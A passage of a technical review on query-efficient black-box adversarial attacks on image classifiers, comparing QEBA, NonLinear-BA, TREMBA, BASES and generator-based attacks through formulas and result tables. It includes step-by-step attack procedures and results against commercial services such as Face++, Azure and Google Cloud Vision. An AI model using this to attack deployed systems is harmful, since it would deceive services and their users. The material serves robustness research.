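The formula shows that labels are surprisingly informative at the boundary. A score-based estimate from the same B directions would have a cosine of about ρ · √(B/k), so using only the signs multiplies the cosine by 0.8. An attacker can make up for this with about 1.6 times as many directions. Label-only attacks need extra queries mainly because they have to find the boundary and stay on it.

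#### The condition on the captured share

In the full space ρ is 1 and k equals d, so the cosine is c · √(B/d). A subspace gives a better estimate only if

ρ > √(k/d)

A random subspace has a ρ of about √(k/d), so it gains nothing here either. Since the cosine grows with √B, a well-chosen subspace reduces the queries needed for a given accuracy by a factor of ρ² · d/k. This is the full saving from fewer dimensions (d/k) multiplied by the proportion of the gradient's squared norm that lies in the subspace (ρ²).

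Li and colleagues reported that with k = d/16 they could reach ρ = 0.5, twice the 0.25 that the condition requires. For B = 100 the formula gives the following values.

| Space | k | ρ | Expected cosine | Queries for a cosine of 0.041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 150,528 | 1 | 0.021 | 400 |
| Random subspace | 9,408 | 0.25 | 0.021 | 400 |
| Chosen subspace | 9,408 | 0.5 | 0.041 | 100 |

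The cosine doubles, so the same accuracy takes a quarter of the queries. Li and colleagues gave the improved cosine as around 0.06, which is too high, since the formula yields at most 0.052 here even with c at its upper limit of 1. Both gradient estimates are also very rough. The one from the smaller space, with a cosine of 0.041, is 87.6 degrees away from the true gradient, and the one from the whole image is 88.8 degrees away.

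This condition involves the number of dimensions, whereas AutoZOOM's involved curvature. A label-only attack that minimises L2 distance benefits less from flat directions, because moving in any useless direction adds to the distance. The number of dimensions therefore probably matters more here than it did for AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10.

### What QEBA saved in practice

Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier with 50 random pairs of ImageNet images, each with a starting image and an image to imitate. They counted an attack as successful once the mean squared difference from the imitated image fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 8 of the 256 levels per colour value, and 0.0001 to about 2.5. The table gives success rates.

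| Threshold | Queries | HopSkipJump | Resized noise | Low frequencies | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three spaces clearly beat the full-size search, but they reduce the number of queries by a factor closer to two than to the four in the worked example. At the looser threshold, QEBA with 10,000 queries did slightly worse than HopSkipJump with 20,000, and at the stricter threshold the two were about equal. One possible reason for the smaller reduction is that HopSkipJump's rule sets the step size from the distance and the round number, regardless of how accurate the estimate is, so the attacker may not take full advantage of a better direction. The captured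 share may also fall during the attack, as the image approaches its final position.

The learned space did no better than the other two. Principal components should capture at least as much of the surrogates' gradients as any other linear space of the same size, but that advantage apparently did not carry over to a different classifier. Li and colleagues suggested that 280,000 gradients were too few to find good components in 150,528 dimensions, and they also used an approximate method to extract the components. Smooth noise, which needs no surrogate models, gave attackers the full reduction in queries on ImageNet.

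The gap was narrower on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the classifier had to tell 100 people apart. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump had brought 76% of the pairs below the stricter threshold, while QEBA had brought 96% below it with either resized noise or low frequencies, and 90% with principal components. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached 90% and all three versions of QEBA reached 100%.

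Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, using one pair of pictures for each. Face++, from the Chinese company MEGVII, compares two faces, and the attack had to make it match a picture of a woman to a particular man. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJump's image still showed two pairs of eyes. Microsoft's Azure service detects faces, and the attack started from a picture of a cat and had to produce a picture of the woman in which the service found no face. HopSkipJump's image had cat ears behind her head. QEBA's perturbations were smaller and smoother in both cases. Both services accept only 8-bit images, and rounding distorts the tiny changes that the attack relies on. QEBA therefore rounds each image before sending it and uses the rounded change in its estimate. These tests show that the attack can work on a deployed system, but two pairs of pictures are too few to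 estimate how often it succeeds.

### Why low frequencies capture so much of the gradient

Resized noise and low-frequency noise performed almost identically because both consist of patterns that vary slowly across the image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger had already argued in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) that such patterns are a good place to search. JPEG compression works because low frequencies carry most of the information that identifies a photograph's content, while high frequencies are often noise. A network that learns to recognise photographs should therefore respond strongly to low-frequency patterns, so its gradient should have a large low-frequency component.

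Guo and colleagues tested this by adding random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often it changed a ResNet-50 classifier's prediction. The noise was most effective when restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, a space with a sixty-fourth of the dimensions, and least effective in the full image space. The test used no optimisation, so it is fairly direct evidence that adversarial directions are more common among low frequencies.

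They then tested how much the restriction hinders an attacker who can compute the gradient. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method that uses the network's weights, inside low-frequency spaces of different sizes.

| Values searched | Mean squared change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 0.000156 | 56% |

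These figures allow a rough estimate of the captured share, ρ. If the classifier were linear, the smallest successful perturbation inside a subspace would be 1/ρ times as long as the smallest one overall, and its mean squared change would be 1/ρ² times as large. With 2,352 values the change was 2.5 times as large, which gives ρ ≈ 0.63, five times the 0.125 that the condition requires. This is also more than the 0.5 that Li and colleagues reported for a space four times as large, though the classifiers differ. The estimate probably overstates the share of any one gradient, because the Carlini-Wagner attack in this test could end in whichever wrong class was easiest to reach with smooth patterns. Even half the estimated share would be about 2.5 times what the condition requires.

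The savings in real attacks were again modest. Guo and colleagues restricted the Boundary Attack to low frequencies, and the median number of queries for an untargeted attack fell from 4,020 to 1,128. But they also fixed the size of its random step, which reduced the queries per iteration from two to one. The median number of iterations fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8. For targeted NES attacks, the median number of queries fell from 22,389 to 12,444, also by a factor of 1.8. The NES attacks kept a quarter of the dimensions, so the maximum saving under the formula would be a factor of four.

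This training-free version of NES also compares well with AutoZOOM. It needed a mean of 17,558 queries on ImageNet, more than the 13,525 that Tu and colleagues reported for AutoZOOM's trained decoder, but its perturbations were about a quarter as long. The two methods attacked different classifiers, so the comparison is only approximate.

#### Where low frequencies do not help

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether such attacks work because the space is smaller or because the frequencies are low. They computed perturbations from the gradients of known models and kept only the lowest frequencies, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. For the same number of dimensions, the low frequencies always did best. Reducing the dimension is therefore not enough by itself, which agrees with the condition on ρ.

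However, the low-frequency limit improved on an unrestricted attack only when the target was a defended model. The defended models were an adversarially trained model, which is a classifier trained on perturbed images to resist them, and versions of it with the image filters from four top entries in a 2017 defence competition. They were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an ordinary classifier. Against an ordinary classifier, the limit made attacks less effective when the attacker had the weights, and it did not help perturbations transfer from other ordinary classifiers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that low-frequency perturbations work against these defences because the defences left models vulnerable to them, not because low frequencies are more effective in general.

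Guo and colleagues nevertheless saved queries on ordinary classifiers, because low-frequency perturbations are easier to find with queries, though no stronger once found. The formula accounts for both results. An attacker who already has the gradient gains nothing by searching fewer dimensions and loses the part of the gradient outside the subspace, so ρ can only weaken the attack. An attacker who must estimate the gradient gains a factor of √(d/k) in accuracy, which can outweigh that loss.

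A query-based attacker has both advantages against defended models. When Guo and colleagues applied JPEG compression or colour-depth reduction before the classifier, the ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress, but the low-frequency version reduced the mean squared change to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries. Success rates against such defences therefore overstate how much a smaller space helps in general.

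Reducing the dimension helps less when images are small. When Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with access to its weights, the success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies to 37.0% with 8 × 8 and 26.5% with 4 × 4. Low-frequency perturbations are also more visible, so one attack may be easier to notice than another with the same measured distortion. On photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, perturbations confined to the lowest 128 × 128 frequencies or fewer were visible under an L∞ limit of 16 of the 256 levels, which usually hides an unrestricted perturbation.

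### Learned projections in the same loop

Principal components are the simplest learned projection, and a neural network can represent much more complicated patterns. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used trained decoders as the projection in QEBA and named the resulting attack NonLinear-BA. The attacker draws a random code v and uses the decoder's output f(v) as the perturbation direction. The rest of QEBA's loop is unchanged.

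NonLinear-BA tested three kinds of network. The first was an ordinary autoencoder. The second was a variational autoencoder, or VAE, whose encoder produces a range of likely codes for each input, so that random codes also decode to plausible outputs. The third was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce outputs that a second network cannot tell from real data. All three learned to produce gradients, whereas AutoZOOM's decoders learned to reproduce photographs. The training set for ImageNet contained 500,000 gradients from five surrogate models. The autoencoder and the VAE had codes of 9,408 numbers, the same k as in QEBA, so comparing them with QEBA isolates the effect of the learned, nonlinear projection.

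#### What the theory supports

A nonlinear decoder has no single subspace, so Li and colleagues replaced the captured share with a quantity that depends on how the decoder behaves near the current point. Let J be the table of its derivatives there, l the smallest factor by which it stretches a small change in the code, and ∇S the true gradient. Their upper bound is

expected cosine ≤ c · √(B/k) · ‖Jᵀ∇S‖ / (l · ‖∇S‖)

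For a linear decoder that preserves lengths, l is 1 and the fraction equals ρ, which gives the QEBA formula. The lower bound uses the largest stretching factor instead of the smallest, and includes another factor that falls as the boundary or the decoder curves more. The two bounds are far apart for a network that stretches some directions much more than others, so they are of little use for a real decoder. The general guarantee is also weaker for a nonlinear projection than for a linear one with the same derivatives, because the nonlinear projection adds curvature.

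Li and colleagues therefore also proved that whenever the score difference between the two classes is nonlinear, some nonlinear projection has a better lower bound than the linear one. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, cites this higher bound to explain why NonLinear-BA can outperform QEBA and HopSkipJump. But the proof gives little support for training a decoder. Its nonlinear projection is the linear one with each output shortened by an amount that depends on the input's length. All the inputs in one estimate have the same length δ, so all the outputs shrink by the same factor. An attacker could get the same improvement with the linear projection and a slightly smaller δ.

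A second construction in the paper shifts the outputs towards the true gradient, which the attacker does not know. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no efficient method guaranteed to find a good nonlinear projection. They trained standard networks as a heuristic instead, so the case for learning a projection rests on their experiments.

#### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using 50 image pairs from each. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 and MNIST images to 224 × 224, which raises d without adding detail and so favours every method that reduces dimensions. The autoencoder and the VAE clearly beat HopSkipJump on all four datasets and beat QEBA in many cases but not all.

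The GAN was much less consistent. On CelebA, where the classifier only had to detect whether a person's mouth was slightly open, the GAN needed a few hundred queries to bring the mean squared difference below 0.0001. The other projections needed more than a thousand, and HopSkipJump needed more than 10,000. The table shows the mean squared difference for one pair of faces.

| Method | After 252 queries | After 603 queries |
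|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.0140 | 0.0072 |
| QEBA, resized noise | 0.0028 | 0.00086 |
| QEBA, low frequencies | 0.0041 | 0.0011 |
| QEBA, principal components | 0.0028 | 0.0010 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0025 | 0.00085 |
| VAE | 0.0023 | 0.00054 |
| GAN | 0.00023 | 0.00010 |

On this pair, the autoencoder ended level with resized noise, while the GAN was already far ahead after 252 queries. Li and colleagues attribute the GAN's success to the simple pattern of this classifier's gradients, which presumably concentrate around the mouth. Where the gradients were more complex, the GAN's attack stopped improving early and left a larger perturbation, which they blame on unstable training. A generator with a narrow range of outputs would behave the same way, because it would be very efficient if the gradient fell within that range but would otherwise get stuck.

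They also measured the cosine between the estimated and true gradients during the attacks, and methods with higher cosines generally reached smaller perturbations sooner. The cosine reached about 0.2 on CelebA but stayed below 0.04 for every method on ImageNet, so the estimates there were inaccurate even with learning. Learning therefore helped most where the gradients had a simple, repeated structure.

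In a test on Face++, the attacker knew nothing about the service's network or training data and used the projections trained on ImageNet gradients. The test covered 40 pairs of faces, with up to 2,500 queries per pair. All six projections, learned and fixed, beat HopSkipJump. The nonlinear ones reduced the perturbation faster at first but ended with slightly larger perturbations than the linear ones. A decoder trained on other classifiers' gradients can therefore help against an unfamiliar system, although here it beat fixed or linear projections only early in the attack.

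## TREMBA, which trains the decoder to fool other classifiers

Huang and Zhang (2019) introduced TREMBA in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*. The attack trains an encoder and a decoder to produce perturbations that fool surrogate models, then searches the decoder's codes for one whose perturbation fools the attacked model. AutoZOOM and NonLinear-BA instead train their decoders to rebuild photographs and gradients, respectively, without checking whether the output fools a classifier. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, TREMBA needed 8 to 14 times fewer queries than NES. AutoZOOM, tested under the same conditions, did far worse than NES.

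### Training and search

The encoder E turns a photograph x into a code z, and the decoder D turns the code into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no value in the image changes by more than ε. The perturbation therefore stays within the L∞ limit without clipping.

For an untargeted attack, training minimises

max( F_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} F_j(x + δ), −κ )

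Here F_j is the surrogate's score for class j before conversion to a probability, and y is the correct class. The difference is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The surrogate misclassifies the image once this lead is negative, but training keeps lowering it until it reaches −κ. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200 because perturbations that fool a surrogate by a wide margin are more likely to fool other models. The targeted loss has the same form but uses the lead of the highest-scoring other class over the target class. The attacker can differentiate the loss through the surrogates, so training works as it does for an ordinary network.

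The attack itself uses only scores from the attacked model.

1. Encode the photograph and query the model with the decoded perturbation added. If this succeeds, the attack ends after one query.
2. Draw 20 codes ν₁ … ν₂₀ from a Gaussian distribution around z, decode each one and query the model on the results.
3. Update z ← z − η/(20σ²) · Σₖ Lₖ · (νₖ − z), where Lₖ is the attacked model's loss for the k-th draw, σ is the spread of the draws and η sets the step size. Then return to step 2.

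TREMBA uses NES to update the code instead of the image. On ImageNet, the code has 1,568 values, about a hundredth of the 150,528 in the image.

### The retest under an L∞ limit

Huang and Zhang used 49,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to train the networks and the other 1,000 for evaluation. Their surrogates were VGG16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, and they attacked four other standard classifiers. The L∞ limit was 0.03125, or 8 of the 256 pixel levels, and each attack could use up to 50,000 queries.

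Two of the competing attacks used the same surrogates but no learned decoder. One ran NES, and the other ran P-RGF, which biases its random directions towards the surrogates' gradient. Each started from a perturbation that already fooled the surrogates. The table gives success rates and average queries for getting photographs classified as "tench", a freshwater fish.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
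|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.86%, 12,283 | 93.89%, 14,418 | 95.65%, 12,538 | 97.76%, 10,276 |
| NES, surrogate start | 96.26%, 6,854 | 95.97%, 8,737 | 96.59%, 8,627 | 98.04%, 9,375 |
| P-RGF, surrogate start | 98.06%, 2,262 | 93.61%, 6,309 | 94.69%, 7,263 | 91.60%, 10,048 |
| AutoZOOM | 25.80%, 40,195 | 26.25%, 39,681 | 31.98%, 37,628 | 27.03%, 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 98.47%, 853 | 96.38%, 1,206 | 98.50%, 1,124 | 99.16%, 1,210 |

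These averages charge failures at the cap. If an attack succeeds on a share s of the images with a mean of q queries, and the best attack in the comparison succeeds on a share s*, the reported figure is

[(s* − s) · 50,000 + s · q] / s*

The best attack therefore gets no penalty for its failures, and the others are penalized only for the gap between their success rates and the best one. Solving for q shows that AutoZOOM's successful attacks on VGG19 took about 12,600 queries, not many more than the roughly 10,800 that NES needed. Over 90% of AutoZOOM's average comes from the penalty for failures, so its main problem in this test was that it rarely succeeded.

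The surrogates account for some of TREMBA's lead. On VGG19, which closely resembles the surrogate VGG16, the P-RGF attack needed less than three times as many queries as TREMBA. On MobileNetV2, which resembles none of the surrogates, P-RGF needed eight times as many and did barely better than plain NES. A surrogate's gradient is of little use when the attacked model has a different design, but the learned decoder remained useful. Huang and Zhang attribute this to the patterns the decoder produces. Its perturbations for "tench" contain something like fish scales, which other classifiers presumably also use to recognise a fish. Tu and colleagues had hoped that a decoder trained on photographs would produce such patterns without being specifically trained to.

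Untargeted attacks were easier for every method. On VGG19, TREMBA needed 88 queries on average, P-RGF with the surrogate start 130, NES 924 and AutoZOOM 5,184. AutoZOOM succeeded on 94% of the images this time, but even its successful attacks took about 2,400 queries.

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 500 queries per image. TREMBA changed the top label on nine of ten images, using 8 queries on average. NES changed seven with an average of 245 queries, and AutoZOOM changed two with 410. Ten images are too few to show that TREMBA succeeds more often than NES, but the difference in queries is large. A changed label is not always a serious error, since the service can replace one reasonable description with another. In TREMBA's example, the service labelled a shark "green", which is clearly wrong.

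### Why AutoZOOM fell behind NES

AutoZOOM succeeded on every ImageNet photograph in its original tests, but those tests penalised L2 distortion without setting a fixed limit on it. If the decoder produced few useful patterns, the attack could still succeed by making them stronger, which an L∞ limit prevents. Consistent with this, raising the L∞ limit from 0.03125 to 0.05 roughly doubled AutoZOOM's targeted success rate on VGG19, to 51%.

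The L∞ limit also favours perturbations that AutoZOOM's decoder has trouble producing. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, under this limit, the best perturbation for a roughly linear classifier follows the sign of the gradient at every input value. A smooth perturbation cannot do this where neighbouring signs differ.

The L∞ limit doesn't fully explain the result, because AutoZOOM needed fewer queries than NES on two of three MNIST networks, also under an L∞ limit. A decoder trained to rebuild simple digits may learn most of the shapes that affect a digit classifier's output, while one trained to rebuild photographs learns mainly broad areas of colour.

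The comparison may also have put AutoZOOM at a disadvantage. AutoZOOM normally uses one direction per step until its first success, but Huang and Zhang removed this rule and gave every attack 20. They did tune its learning rate and use the decoder design from the original paper. When they varied the number of directions in untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121, AutoZOOM did worse with 10 per step (6,052 queries) than with 50 (4,366). These results don't suggest that fewer directions would have helped, although Huang and Zhang did not test one per step. They also cite two earlier comparisons in which AutoZOOM sometimes did worse than NES.

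### How much the small code contributes

TREMBA searches a small space, starts from a good perturbation and uses a decoder trained on surrogates, and any of the three could explain its lead. To test the first explanation, Huang and Zhang shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 values, a third as many as TREMBA's code has. AutoZOOM's untargeted success rate on VGG19 fell from 94% to 64%, and its average number of queries rose from 5,184 to 19,684. P-RGF became slower on three of the four classifiers when they set its search space to the same dimension as TREMBA's. A small search space is therefore not enough to explain TREMBA's lead, but the tests don't show how much TREMBA gains from its small code, because Huang and Zhang did not vary its size.

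The starting point explains most of the untargeted results when the limit is loose. With a limit of 0.05, TREMBA averaged 8 queries on VGG19. An attack that has to search uses at least 21 queries, one for the starting point and 20 for the first step, so at least 65% of the attacks must have succeeded on the first query. Those were pure transfer attacks, in which the encoder and decoder produced a perturbation in one pass without any search. The targeted attacks in the table took about 40 to 60 steps on average, so the search through the code matters for them.

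### Adversarially trained models

The ranking of AutoZOOM and NES reverses when the attacked model is adversarially trained. Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks on two such models, again with a limit of 0.03125, and trained TREMBA on a different adversarially trained model in each case.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.17%, 24,521 | 29.72%, 26,526 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.70%, 14,870 | 38.75%, 14,605 |
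| TREMBA | 42.73%, 2,528 | 49.59%, 5,985 |

Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM gains here because its perturbations are mostly low-frequency, which agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found about defended models. TREMBA's first guess, made with a single pass through the network, is weaker against these models and seldom fools them. Optimising the starting code on the surrogate before querying the target reduced the ImageNet average to 4,771 queries.

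TREMBA's success depends on having a surrogate with a defence similar to the target's. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) trained it on the original four undefended surrogates and halved the perturbation limit to 4/255. Its untargeted success rate was 89.56% against an ordinary ResNet-50, but 3.56% against an adversarially trained one and between 1.1% and 1.5% against four of the strongest defended models. The Square Attack, which tries random square patches of colour and uses no surrogate or decoder, did better against the defended models, reaching 16% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and almost 9% on those four.

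Switching to defended surrogates helped most attacks on defended models, but it reduced TREMBA's success against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 89.56% to 67.54%. Djilani and colleagues also found that the gradients of defended models are closer in direction to each other than to the gradients of ordinary models. An attacker who does not know how the target was trained therefore has to guess which surrogates to use.

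### Trading surrogates for queries

TREMBA saves queries by doing most of its computation in advance on models the attacker owns. *Back in Black* notes that this requires full access to at least one pre-trained model. In the ImageNet tests, the surrogates and the attacked models had all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same collection, and the decoder learned from photographs of those classes. Each target class also needs its own encoder and decoder. Huang and Zhang ran 500 passes over the training images, or 24.5 million training examples per class for 49,000 photographs. Covering every ImageNet class would take a thousand such runs. They suggest that a single network that takes the target class as an input could replace the separate networks, but they did not build one.

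An attacker with more surrogates can succeed with far fewer queries. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) proposed BASES in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. The method searches over the weight given to each surrogate. It starts with equal weights and computes a perturbation that minimises the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. If that perturbation fails, BASES slightly raises and then lowers one surrogate's weight, recomputes the perturbation each time, and keeps the version that brings the attacked model's output closer to the attacker's goal. With 20 surrogates, it searches over only 20 values. The step from weights to perturbation serves as the decoder, although it is a new optimisation for every query, not a trained network.

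Cai and colleagues compared TREMBA with BASES in targeted attacks with a loose L∞ limit of 16/255, allowing TREMBA up to 500 queries and BASES up to 50. They also tested a hybrid that starts from the same equally weighted perturbation as BASES and then runs the Square Attack on the full image for up to 500 queries.

| Attack | Surrogates | Values searched | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
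| TREMBA | 4 | 1,568 | 89.2%, 92 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries |
| Hybrid with Square Attack | 20 | 150,528 | 64.7%, 34 queries | 83.8%, 24.5 queries |
| BASES | 20 | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 99.4%, 1.8 queries |

The query averages appear to exclude failed attacks, whereas Huang and Zhang's include them. TREMBA's results cover only the six target classes for which trained networks were available.

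The hybrid is the most informative comparison because it has the same surrogates and starting image as BASES. On DenseNet-121, that starting image already succeeded 75.5% of the time. The Square Attack then succeeded on about a third of the remaining images, while BASES succeeded on nearly all of them with a tenth of the query budget. The methods differ in more than dimension, since BASES uses its surrogates before every query and the hybrid uses them only once. Still, the result shows that searching a small space can save many queries if nearly every point in it is a plausible attack.

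The number of surrogates matters because the weights in BASES can only combine the surrogates available. With four surrogates, BASES beat TREMBA at very low query counts, but TREMBA reached a higher success rate with more queries. A trained decoder apparently covers a wider range of perturbations than four weights do. BASES also needs more computation during the attack. With 20 surrogates, each query took about 18 seconds on the graphics card used in the tests. Against Google Cloud Vision, BASES succeeded on 91% of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries and a perturbation limit of 12/255.

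*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two other attacks. DifAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate what the picture shows from what makes it adversarial, then searches only over the second part. CGAttack learns a distribution of perturbations from surrogates, then keeps some of its parameters fixed and adjusts the rest using queries to the attacked model.

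### A decoder from one model's gradients

The method of Liu and colleagues (2026) requires much less of the attacker than TREMBA does. It uses one surrogate, DenseNet-121, and 9,000 images that need not resemble the attacked model's data. One decoder works for every target class, and they build it in three steps.

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient for each image.
2. Multiply the gradient by an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the surrogate's decision. This suppresses noise in unimportant areas.
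3. Train an autoencoder to rebuild both the original and the masked gradient, with the loss ‖g − ĝ‖² + α · ‖m − m̂‖². Here g is the gradient, m its masked version, ĝ and m̂ the rebuilt versions, and α a weight.

The decoder is trained without the attacked model's gradients. The attacker then draws random codes and uses the decoded outputs as directions in an existing attack, as in NonLinear-BA. The table gives the median L2 distortion for HopSkipJump and for the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions*, each with and without the decoder. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars covers 196 kinds of car.

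| Attack | Attacked model | Without decoder | With decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| HopSkipJump | Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Bandit attack | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 11.18 | 2.73 |
| Bandit attack | ImageNet | 10.55 | 4.00 |

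The largest reported query saving is also on the birds. HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries without the decoder, and fewer than 1,000 with it, to bring the classifier's accuracy down to 66% at an L2 limit of 2. HopSkipJump gained much less from the decoder on ImageNet and Stanford Cars. Most of the tests used 100 images.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the low rank of adversarial perturbations, but they measured the rank of each perturbation separately. They treated each one as a grid of numbers and broke it down into patterns, each the product of one column and one row. Keeping the strongest 20% of these patterns raised the median distortion of the Carlini-Wagner attack only from 2.27 to 2.44. This shows that each perturbation has a simple structure, but not that perturbations for different images share the same patterns, as a fixed decoder requires.

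The attack results are better evidence that they do. For a bird classifier trained from scratch, the unrestricted HopSkipJump attack had a median distortion of 1.81. A decoder trained on gradients from ImageNet photographs reduced it to 0.58, one trained on pictures of cars to 0.79, and one trained on celebrity faces to 0.75. Training with only 1,000 ImageNet photographs still reduced it to 0.72.

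A decoder trained on faces can more than halve the distortion on birds, so much of what it learned has nothing to do with birds. It may have learned little more than that gradients vary smoothly across an image, which resized or low-frequency noise exploits without any training. Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with either kind of noise. They did test principal components, which performed about as well as the unrestricted attack, although they had clearly helped in QEBA. But Liu and colleagues extracted 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images. If each image supplied one gradient, there were too few gradients to determine that many components, so the result is weak evidence about linear projections in general.

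The decoder also helped against adversarially trained models, even though its surrogate was trained normally. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, HopSkipJump reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy to 58% without the decoder and 47% with it. Djilani and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same released model at the same limit, and TREMBA with normally trained surrogates succeeded only 4% of the time. The image samples and query budgets differed, but the way each attack uses its decoder probably matters too. TREMBA can only submit perturbations that its decoder produces, whereas HopSkipJump, as in QEBA, takes only its search directions from the smaller space.

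## Searching in the latent space of image generators

AutoZOOM and TREMBA decode a perturbation and add it to the photograph. An attacker can instead search the latent space of an image generator and submit the generated picture. Such a picture tends to look natural even when most of its pixels differ from the photograph's. However, the attacker is limited to pictures the generator can make, and most generators cannot reproduce a given photograph exactly.

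### Decoding the whole image

Let E be an encoder, G the generator, and z_s = E(x₀) the code of the original photograph x₀. An attack that decodes the whole image submits G(z) for some code z near z_s. Even before the search starts, the picture is G(z_s) instead of x₀. The difference x₀ − G(z_s) is the reconstruction error, and the total change to the photograph has two parts:

G(z) − x₀ = [G(z) − G(z_s)] − [x₀ − G(z_s)]

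The first bracket is the change the attacker searched for, and the second is the reconstruction error. As z approaches z_s, the first bracket shrinks toward zero but the second stays the same. The reconstruction error can change the classifier's answer on its own, which inflates the attack's success rate unless the tester excludes those images.

### Judging attacks without a pixel limit

Recolouring a car changes thousands of pixels by a large amount, but the picture still shows a car. An L∞ or L2 limit would rule out this change, so attacks on whole images usually don't use one. Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples and judge them mostly by three scores.

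- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two pictures patch by patch. Identical pictures score 1.
- LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both pictures to an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal values are. Identical pictures score 0.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of pictures with a reference set. It takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of a network's features over each set and computes ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Lower is better.

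FID does not compare each picture with its original, so an attack that replaced every dog with a different realistic dog could still score well. None of the three scores measures whether the picture still shows what it showed before. Under a small limit on pixel changes, a tester can assume that it does, but without that limit the classifier's new answer may be correct. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) generated 1,000 random faces, and a classifier covering 307 people assigned them to 183 of those people. Na, Ji and Kim pointed out that these faces do not count as adversarial, because each may resemble the person it was assigned to.

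### Two early attacks

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) avoids reconstruction error by using a normalizing flow, an invertible generator in which each image has one code that decodes to exactly the same image. But the code has as many values as the image, so the attacker searches no fewer dimensions. AdvFlow runs NES on the code, with 20 draws per step, and clips each decoded image to an L∞ limit of 8 of the 256 pixel levels.

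AdvFlow's latent space has as many dimensions as the image, so comparing AdvFlow with 𝒩Attack, a similar search on the pixels, shows the effect of the learned generator. On the CIFAR-10 images for which every tested attack succeeded, AdvFlow needed a mean of 949 queries against an ordinary classifier, compared with 238 for 𝒩Attack. Against three adversarially trained models, AdvFlow needed fewer queries than 𝒩Attack, 422 to 437 compared with 875 to 973. AdvFlow also succeeded slightly more often against those models, on about 41% of images compared with 37 to 39% for 𝒩Attack.

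AdvFlow's larger benefit was that its adversarial images were harder to detect. Given one adversarial and one clean CIFAR-10 image, a standard detector ranked the adversarial one as more suspicious 98% of the time for 𝒩Attack and 67% of the time for AdvFlow, where guessing would give 50%. With an untrained flow the figure was 99.5%, so the improvement came from training on real images. On SVHN, the same detector's figure was only slightly lower for AdvFlow (65%) than for 𝒩Attack (73%). Flows are hard to train on large, varied photographs, so for ImageNet Dolatabadi and colleagues ran the flow at 64 × 64 and enlarged the resulting perturbation by interpolation, which again acts as a decoder.

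Latent-HSJA, the attack by Na and colleagues, does reduce the number of dimensions. It uses StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, which represents a picture of more than three million values by a code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 values. The attacker encodes the face to imitate and a face of the target person, then runs HopSkipJump on the codes. This moves the target's code towards the other while the classifier still names the target person. The table compares Latent-HSJA with HopSkipJump on pixels, for 100 images and a classifier that recognises 307 people. SIM is a similarity score from a face-recognition network, and higher is better.

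| Queries | SIM, pixels | SIM, codes | LPIPS, pixels | LPIPS, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
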